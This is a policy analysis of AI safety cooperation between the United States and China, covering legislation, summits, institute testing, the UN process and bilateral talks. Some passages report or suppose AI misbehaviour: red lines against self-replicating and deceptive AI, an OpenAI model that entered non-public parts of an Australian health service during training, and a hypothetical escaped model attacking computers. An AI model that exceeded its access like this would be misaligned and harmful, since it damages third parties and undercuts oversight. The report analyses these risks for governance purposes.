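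An organisation that broke the research rules could be fined up to $100 million, and a person up to $1 million. Either would lose federal grants and contracts and could not receive new federal funding for five years. The bill also adds the research offence to the list of aggravated felonies in immigration law, so a permanent resident convicted of working on AI with a former classmate in Beijing could be deported.

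It contains no exemption for safety research. An American who helped Chinese scientists design a way to verify an agreement would break the law, as would one who helped them train a stronger model. Its definition of AI also covers any automated system that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which could include hospital scheduling software. Experts who met to discuss safety, as RAND suggests, would risk breaking the law once they began discussing research.

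Gupta and Reddie warned in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (2025) that the bill could damage America's own technical lead. Congress has shown little interest in it. LegiScan's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) lists one sponsor and no amendments, and the bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in the summer of 2026. It will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027, though Hawley could reintroduce it.

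### What the scientists have agreed

Leading Chinese and Western scientists have kept meeting. In October 2023 the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, the Canadian Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* lists five meetings so far.

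| Meeting | What the scientists called for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | An international process for coordinating on advanced AI |
| Beijing, 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, 2024 | Emergency plans, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Systems that stay under human control, and research into making AI safe by design |
| London, 2026 | A declaration that addresses the loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI |

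The Beijing statement is the most specific. It would prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves on their own, seek power or deceive their creators, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. It would also prohibit systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. In Venice the scientists added a way to apply these limits. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their own governments that a system won't cross the lines, and countries could make market access depend on meeting global standards.

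Hacking tests show that developers in both countries have since moved towards at least one of these lines. The scientists cannot stop this. They sign the statements as individuals, and no government has promised to follow them.

Their agreement is still useful evidence, because scientists who compete with each other, and whose governments distrust each other, have described the same dangers for three years. The Venice statement and Bucknall and colleagues both favour research on verification, but these are not independent opinions, since Bengio signed the statement and co-wrote the paper. A wider group has also agreed on what to study. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to a list of research priorities in Singapore in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*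 (2026) includes ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI and to test models securely. Both groups are mostly coordinating, which Bucknall and colleagues use to mean agreeing on goals and then working separately.

The dialogues may have more effect by persuading both governments that a race is dangerous, since they would then need to trust each other less. On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials in 2025. That summer Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, warned publicly that humans could lose control of AI that improves itself.

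American politicians can draw criticism for listening to Chinese scientists. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders invited two of them, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, to discuss the dangers of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", Pekingnology reported.

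## China's place in AI summits, safety institutes and global bodies

The scientists who drew up the Beijing red lines could not enforce them. Governments could do more, and since 2023 they have tried to agree on AI safety at summits to which China was invited, in a network of testing institutes without China, and in competing global bodies. Supporters of excluding China expect a small group of like-minded states to write stronger safety standards than a large, divided one. Critics answer that standards written without China won't bind some of the AI systems that matter most.

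### Britain's invitation to Bletchley Park

In autumn 2023 Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. He argued that a serious strategy for AI meant "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation because she thought Beijing saw AI as a tool of state control and national security.

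Truss's point is a good reason not to give Chinese officials surveillance technology, but a weaker reason to exclude them from a summit, where delegates mostly exchange speeches. A more serious worry was that China would gain a say in rules it didn't intend to follow. Beijing suspected that the West would write the rules alone. Two weeks before the summit, Xi had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed "exclusive groups".

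Sunak compromised by dividing the summit in two. On the first day, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session, and Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences took part. China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, acknowledging that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day, a smaller group met without China. Ten governments, the EU and several leading AI companies agreed that governments should help test powerful models before and after release.

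Only the small group agreed to act on the danger that the large group had acknowledged, and its commitments were voluntary. There is no sign that China gained any technical advantage from attending. The summit also commissioned a regular scientific report on AI safety, led by Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel of experts nominated by about 30 countries, including China.

### Who signed at Seoul, Paris and Delhi

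| Summit | Who backed the main statement | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Signed | Refused | Refused |
| Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed | Signed |

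The Seoul statement was more specific than Bletchley's. Ministers agreed to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, and they hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit in Paris. China did not sign, which fits the view that a group without it can go further, although the countries that signed never agreed on any thresholds.

Sixteen AI companies, including China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), made a separate promise at Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Each would set its own risk thresholds and would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. At the end of 2025, the American testing organisation METR counted 12 companies with such a framework. None of the Chinese signatories was among them, though several other signatories were missing too. Z.ai later released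 GLM-5.3 with weak safeguards.

In Paris the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes. The United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which Britain said was too vague about governance and too weak on national security. China signed it, but the statement required very little of its signatories.

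All three signed the Delhi declaration, which was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios of the White House said at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The organisers had brought both powers back by largely dropping safety, the subject the summits began with.

### How the institutes test together

The safety institutes have done more practical work. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The other members were all American partners, though V-Dem classes one of them, Singapore, as an autocracy.

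The institutes wanted their tests to give comparable results. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. They measured its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it made up facts instead of relying on a text it had been given. Even small differences in method, such as the wording of a prompt, could change the score.

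Singapore led the second exercise in early 2025. The testers gave two open-weight models, one from Mistral and one from Google, more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. People and another AI model judged the answers. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and the AI judge sometimes disagreed with the human judges. The languages included Mandarin and Cantonese, but no mainland Chinese institute took part.

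The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the tests for hacking. The testers focused more on testing methods than on ranking the models, because a choice such as how many attempts to give an agent can determine whether it looks dangerous.

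Kimi K3, for example, completed the British and American institutes' simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Suppose its true success rate is 10%. A tester who allows a single attempt will see it fail nine times out of ten. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65.

Two honest institutes could therefore test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. A treaty that relied on such tests would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed as well as the score.

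The network does not set limits and has moved further from doing so. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The published participant lists for the second and third exercises don't include the United States, so China was not the only major power missing from the network's later work.

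The new purpose could make it easier to involve China, which might object to joining an American-led safety group but has less reason to object to comparing measurements. The second exercise, for instance, used models that anyone could download. Including China in work on unpublished tests would be much harder, because those tests have to stay secret.

### China's own safety association

Around the Paris summit in February 2025, China announced a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It brings together universities and research centres, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and mainly represents Chinese experts in dealings with other countries. It has no known authority to make a developer delay a model. A foreign institute that found a serious danger in a Chinese model could tell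 the association, but would still depend on the government or the company to act.

China is also building its own forum for testing AI models. In July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched an international initiative to pool tests and testing capacity, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). If the initiative attracts members, two groups will be developing ways to test the same models.

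### Dangerous abilities in Chinese and Western frameworks

Chinese and Western safety frameworks increasingly describe the same dangers. The second edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, prepared under the internet regulator's guidance and published in September 2025, covers loss of human control and the use of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, both of which worry Western developers. But it doesn't set a measurable level of ability at which a developer has to stop.

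A voluntary framework from Concordia AI and the Shanghai laboratory, published two months earlier, comes closer. Under the framework, a model that crosses a yellow line needs tighter controls, and a developer should stop developing or releasing one that crosses a red line. The Shanghai researchers tested recent Chinese and foreign models in 2025 and found that some had crossed yellow lines, for example in their ability to persuade people, but none had crossed a red line. Those results are now out of date because they predate models that can build a complete cyberattack by themselves.

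OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use similar thresholds in their own policies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks signatories to define levels of severe risk and say what they will do at each. On both sides, the developer usually sets the threshold and decides whether its model has reached it, though Western developers publish more of their test results.

### Testing before release

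China is stricter than the United States about compulsory testing. Since August 2023 a company has needed to pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A technical standard from 2024 explains how to test the model:

- The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
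- The company also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. It tests at least 300 of them, and the model must refuse at least 95%.
- On a third set, of harmless questions about sensitive subjects, the model may refuse no more than 5%.

In the United States, testing before release is voluntary. CAISI has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government early access, but Tanner and colleagues point out that it does not directly mention testing and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. European law, by contrast, requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce severe risks.

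The Chinese test, however, is poorly designed to prevent a catastrophe. The 31 risks mostly concern unacceptable content, such as discrimination, pornography and false information, rather than dangerous abilities. A model that can find and exploit software flaws could still pass. The requirement also applies to services for the public in mainland China, so it doesn't clearly cover a company that publishes model weights for foreigners to download.

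### Political content

The first risk listed in the Chinese standard is content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. A Chinese developer therefore has to make its model politically obedient to get it approved. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested.

Western governments don't require this of models sold to the public. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral models. That order too gives officials some influence over political answers, but it covers only government purchases, and criticism of the president remains legal.

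This difference limits what a common standard can cover. The United States and its allies are unlikely to accept the whole Chinese test, because doing so would endorse censorship, and Beijing is equally unlikely to give up the test to join a Western standard. The two sides could instead agree on tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control and leave political content to national law. Developing countries face a more immediate problem, because a government that copies China's testing system could end up copying its political controls too.

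### The organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organisation a year earlier. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela and Ethiopia. WAICO is outside the United Nations system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

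Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that WAICO's founding agreement commits it to making AI beneficial, safe and fair. WAICO has produced no known safety standard so far. China's most concrete offer was 5,000 training places over five years, mainly for people from developing countries. Many governments want this kind of help, and it will probably attract more members to WAICO than a strict testing rule would.

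UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He probably wanted to keep China involved in the UN's own work, but an organisation that China hosts could also draw governments away from that work.

The American-led Pax Silica had grown to 24 signatories by the end of a summit in June 2026. At the summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement in favour of AI-led growth. Kazakhstan, an authoritarian state, joined Pax Silica and three weeks later helped to found WAICO, so it evidently does not think it has to choose between Washington and Beijing.

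### What the United Nations has set up

The UN process includes both China and the United States, at least formally. In 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against them. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa lead the panel.

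All 193 member states could attend the Dialogue's first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. China used the meeting to appeal to poorer countries. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the panel, told delegates that these countries lacked the means to test AI and set standards, and recommended open-source models to meet local needs (Wang and Chen, 2026, *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, Xinhua).

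More than 1,500 written submissions arrived before the session. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building their countries' AI capacity first, while most of the others put safety first. Guterres said later that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined a discussion of AI governance before. This helps to explain the difference, because a country with no AI industry and few computers has more to gain from training and equipment than from a limit on frontier models.

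In its first report, the panel warned that the ability of AI agents to complete software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lagged behind. It added that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. But the panel's leaders declined to recommend any policies because they thought this would make their evidence look political. That may help keep both Beijing and Washington reading the panel's reports, but somebody else has to turn the evidence into rules. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

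### The calls of autumn 2026

Finland, Norway and other middle powers then tried to go faster. On 21 September their leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asked companies to accept compulsory testing before release and independent evaluation. It also proposed exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Within days 26 countries had joined, but not the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

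French President Emmanuel Macron followed on 9 November with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which he asked companies as well as governments to sign. Canada, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed on the first day, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. China didn't sign, and neither did Google, Meta or the United States, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had signed by the next day.

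The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains some useful promises:

- Signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of their model tests in a common format.
- Developers will have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
- Governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting serious risks.

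Developers also acknowledged the danger of people removing safeguards from open-weight models, though they did not say what they would do about it.

Other parts are much weaker. Developers will support independent tests "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism would help countries warn each other of accidents. The French and Dutch governments' versions list verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits it. The Canadian page names only the first six countries, so it may reproduce an earlier draft. The declaration sets no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

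Guterres made the broadest appeal at a summit in Barbados on 23 November. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he asked UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported that the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and basic transparency rules. The next day he told the Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes, that governments also needed common ways to verify risks.

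A year is very little time for such an agreement, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue it. The Dialogue's New York session, about halfway through that year, is an obvious place to negotiate. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that Britain plans to take international AI standards to the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The United States and China also belong to the G20, which is much smaller than the UN.

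### Do small groups write stronger standards?

| Agreement or appeal | Supporters | Main demand or promise |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Recognise that AI could cause catastrophic harm |
| Bletchley testing agreement | 10 countries, the EU and AI companies | Voluntary testing with governments |
| Delhi declaration | 88 countries and organisations | Voluntary cooperation, mainly on AI's benefits |
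| September call | 26 countries within days | Companies should accept compulsory tests |
| Paris Call | 18 national leaders and 11 from AI companies by 23 November | Shutdown mechanisms, and outside tests "where appropriate" |
| EU AI Act | 27 countries | A legal duty to test the most powerful models, with fines |

The statements with the most signatories are weak. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley and Delhi statements, neither of which obliged anyone to do anything specific. The strictest rules come from the EU, which can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

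But the EU's strength comes from its courts and its power to make laws, which a new coalition of democracies wouldn't automatically have. The EU also includes Hungary, which V-Dem doesn't count as a democracy. The safety institute network is small and its members mostly get on well, but it has produced methods rather than standards.

The two appeals of autumn 2026 also suggest that an appeal's strictness depends less on how many parties sign it than on whether the signatories have to make the sacrifices. The September call is stricter than the Paris Call even though more countries backed it. Its signatories were asking for sacrifices from companies that had not signed, while the companies in Paris were negotiating promises they would have to keep. The Paris Call may still achieve more, because OpenAI and Anthropic can shut down a model and most of the governments behind the September call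 can't.

Shared democratic values don't explain the pattern well either. The United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Kazakhstan all supported compulsory testing in September, while the United States stayed out. The three autocracies gave up little by supporting it, since none of them has a frontier developer to restrain. Even so, a group limited to democracies would have excluded these three willing governments and still lacked the United States, which has the most influence over frontier AI.

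### Can standards bind without China?

The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. By that rough measure, a standard that bound everyone except China would cover about 85% of the total, while one that bound everyone except the United States would cover about 25%. The American refusal to sign therefore leaves a bigger gap than China's. Signatures from American companies fill part of that gap, but companies can withdraw their promises more easily than a government can repeal a law.

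Computing power understates China's importance, however, because the best models that anyone can download are Chinese. Foreign governments can still influence Chinese developers without an agreement. The EU's AI Act applies to any model that a company puts on the European market, wherever it was trained. The law presumes that a model poses a severe risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. A common approximation is

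training calculations = 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training text.

DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations in training. That is only a third of the EU's threshold, although V3 was close to the frontier when it appeared in late 2024. Regulators can also designate models below the threshold, and more recent Chinese models may be well over it. But a threshold that seemed high enough for American developers could miss a Chinese competitor that had learned to train more efficiently because it was short of chips.

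Macron wants to go further and make access to markets depend on accepting the Paris Call's principles. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, similarly wants governments to buy a model only if they can cut it off in an emergency. This could work for a service that a Chinese company sells online, but not for a model that somebody has already downloaded. The developer of a free model also has few sales to lose.

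Foreign institutes can also put some pressure on Chinese developers by testing their open-weight models and publishing the results, as with Kimi K3. But only the Chinese government can reliably stop a Chinese company from publishing dangerous weights. So the critics are right that a standard written without China won't bind Chinese models, even if it can influence them. The same is true of American models and a standard written without the United States.

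### Agreement on the dangers

Chinese and Western approaches have begun to converge without a formal agreement. At a Brookings forum in July 2026, participants saw international meetings moving towards a common view of AI's risks, partly because the UN panel and Bengio's international report had identified many of the same ones. China's official framework now covers the risks of loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. The Shanghai framework's red and yellow lines resemble American companies' safety policies.

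Both sides have moved less on testing and hardly at all on enforcement. China tests mainly for forbidden content, while the American and British institutes test mainly for dangerous abilities. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to let outsiders decide when one of its companies must stop. The United States has also become less willing to discuss AI safety in large international meetings since Bletchley, which has partly reopened the gap that China had narrowed.

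Similar words can also mean different things. A Chinese laboratory and a British institute might both report that a model is below the threshold for dangerous hacking, even though one allowed it a single attempt and the other ten. The two sides could check for such differences at little expense by running the same public test on the same open-weight model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and comparing results. Neither would have to reveal a secret or join the other's organisation, and any future agreement that used such thresholds would need this work first.

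## Government talks between the United States and China

The United States and China could settle some of these questions between themselves without waiting for a summit or the UN. They have held occasional talks on AI since 2024, and have made one joint promise about nuclear weapons and agreed to warn each other of AI incidents. American officials also describe a promise about other military uses of AI, but China has not confirmed it.

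### One meeting in Geneva

In November 2023 the two governments agreed that they needed formal talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

The United States sent technical experts to the talks, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra, who was then at the White House and now works for Anthropic, led the American delegation. The foreign ministry department that handles relations with the United States led the Chinese delegation, with the science ministry and the internet regulator in supporting roles.

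Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes the mismatch to the governments' different aims. Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as earlier talks on climate change had done, while Washington wanted to manage specific security risks. The meeting itself was therefore useful to Beijing, but Washington had little reason to meet again without results.

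No second meeting took place before Biden left office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the channel ended when the president changed, mainly because of how the US government had staffed it. One person who urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks recalled in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the team "didn't seem particularly interested".

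### The promise about nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese government repeated the point in its own summary of the meeting. Before the talks resumed in 2026, Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

Both sides gave up very little by making the promise. Neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and American policy already required a human decision. The promise also covers only the decision to launch. AI could still interpret the radar data, estimate the size of an attack and recommend a response to a leader who has a few minutes to decide. Neither side can check the other's compliance, because nuclear command systems are among any state's most closely kept secrets. The promise is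 mainly useful because it gives officials wording that both leaders have accepted and that could be extended to the warning systems leaders rely on.

### How the talks resumed

The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in April 2026 and changed the Trump administration's mind about AI talks with China. *Fears of an AI breakthrough* reports that officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. During the visit, he and Xi Jinping agreed to launch government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, though they did not formally establish a dialogue.

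Arranging a meeting took another four months. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the plan as the first official talks between the two countries devoted exclusively to AI since Trump returned to office. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng instead discussed AI during a round of trade negotiations in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence, after three paragraphs on trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry later described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

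Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks, whereas the officials in charge in 2026 also negotiate tariffs. Bessent and He are much more senior than the Geneva delegates and can get a decision from their leaders quickly. But AI safety is now discussed alongside soybeans and rare earths, so either government could offer or withhold progress on AI safety to win concessions on other issues.

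### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The American wording below is from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording is from the Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

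| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Warning line | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

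The two lists differ only in what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. Beijing doesn't seem to have adopted his term. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the leaders' November meeting, Trump proposes cooperation on "super intelligence", while Xi talks about "artificial intelligence".

This is mostly harmless, but it could cause trouble in a written agreement. As researchers use the term, "SI incidents" would leave out accidents involving today's models, which American officials clearly don't intend. The two sides could avoid the problem by defining an incident by what the system did, whatever they call the system.

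The two governments disagree more seriously about what the talks are for. Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A month later, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, 2026, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*). A warning line fits both positions because it needs no common rules about how companies build AI. A shared limit on dangerous models would be much harder to reconcile with Kratsios's statement.

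### Bessent's agenda for November

Bessent gave the most detail on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command of the technology. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. He said the aim was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

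China's public summary did not list these subjects (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026), so they are best read as an American agenda. Testing is probably the more promising subject, because Chinese and American testers look for different things and each side has experience the other lacks. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. For example, the two sides could compare how many attempts they give a model in a hacking test without showing each other the test.

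It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date. Yonhap had guessed in September that "the next exchange" meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent said that meeting would advance the dialogue. No report of a separate session seems to have appeared by early December. Officials may have met privately, or both governments may count Shenzhen as the exchange. But the leaders talked there for about an hour and also had to cover trade and Taiwan, which left little time to compare tests.

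### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit hosted by China. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", Lawder and Chiacu reported. Bessent also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that humans must be involved in launching any "major military operation".

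These are three different promises. The first would cover every military decision that involves AI, including a drone's choice of target. The second would allow a drone to choose its own target in a minor action. The third covers only the launch, so a general could order an attack and leave the rest to machines. Bessent did not define "major" or explain what a human has to do to count as involved. An officer who approves a hundred computer-generated targets in an hour is involved in a sense, but may not exercise much judgment.

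Beijing's accounts don't confirm any of the three versions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report doesn't mention military decisions or an agreement about them, and the longer Chinese version adds nothing on the subject. China has not denied Bessent's account, which is consistent with Xi's statement.

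The understanding is therefore weaker than the one from Lima, which both governments put in writing. The official record contains nothing about weapons, so a Chinese commander could not use it to find out what Xi had promised. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. Both governments could easily fix part of this by publishing the same one-sentence statement when Trump and Xi meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

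### What an incident channel needs

The incident channel could be the most useful result of the talks, because it deals with a danger that neither country can manage alone. If an American model escaped its developer's control and began breaking into Chinese computers, Chinese officials might think the US government was attacking them. A quick warning through the channel could prevent retaliation and help Chinese engineers stop the model.

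Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that the United States and China would need designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

| Requirement | What the governments have to decide | What they have said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | Whether it includes escaped models, break-ins and criminal use | Bessent spoke of incidents involving a country's own models |
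| Threshold | How serious an incident must be | "Serious", or a threat to national security |
| Staff | Who sends and receives warnings at night | Nothing |
| Time limit | Hours or days, and when the clock starts | Warnings should be prompt |
| Duty to reply | Whether the receiver must acknowledge and investigate | Nothing |

The threshold for reporting incidents matters. In June 2026, during an internal training exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. A rule based on harm done would not have required anyone to report this, whereas a rule covering any model that breaks into an outside computer without permission would have. The second rule would produce more false alarms, but it would also give warning of dangerous behaviour before it caused much damage.

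The same case shows why a time limit for governments isn't enough. The breach happened in June, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The US government can't warn China about an incident that an American company hasn't reported. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore doubts that the governments would use the channel effectively, and Lim and Kok note that it has no role for private companies. Chinese regulations do at least require some incident reports.

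Open-weight models are even harder to cover. When an attacker used a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks this autumn, the South Koreans knew more about the incident than either DeepSeek or the Chinese government. A channel that only covers each country's warnings about its own models would have carried no warning of this attack. The definition would have to let either side report an attack involving the other's models and ask for help.

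The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem in 1971. They agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could start a nuclear war. The agreement therefore specified which incidents counted, how serious they had to be and how quickly each side had to give notice. In 1987 the two countries added centres in both capitals, staffed day and night. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche also cites Cold War contacts as a model. He argues that Washington and Beijing still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

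### Calls that China didn't take

Earlier lines of communication between the two countries have failed during crises. In 1999 American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts afterwards. An incident channel is meant for accidents like this one that look like attacks.

The closest military example is from February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina and the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the two countries' defence ministers. A secure telephone link had connected American and Chinese defence officials since 2008, but China refused the call. Its defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

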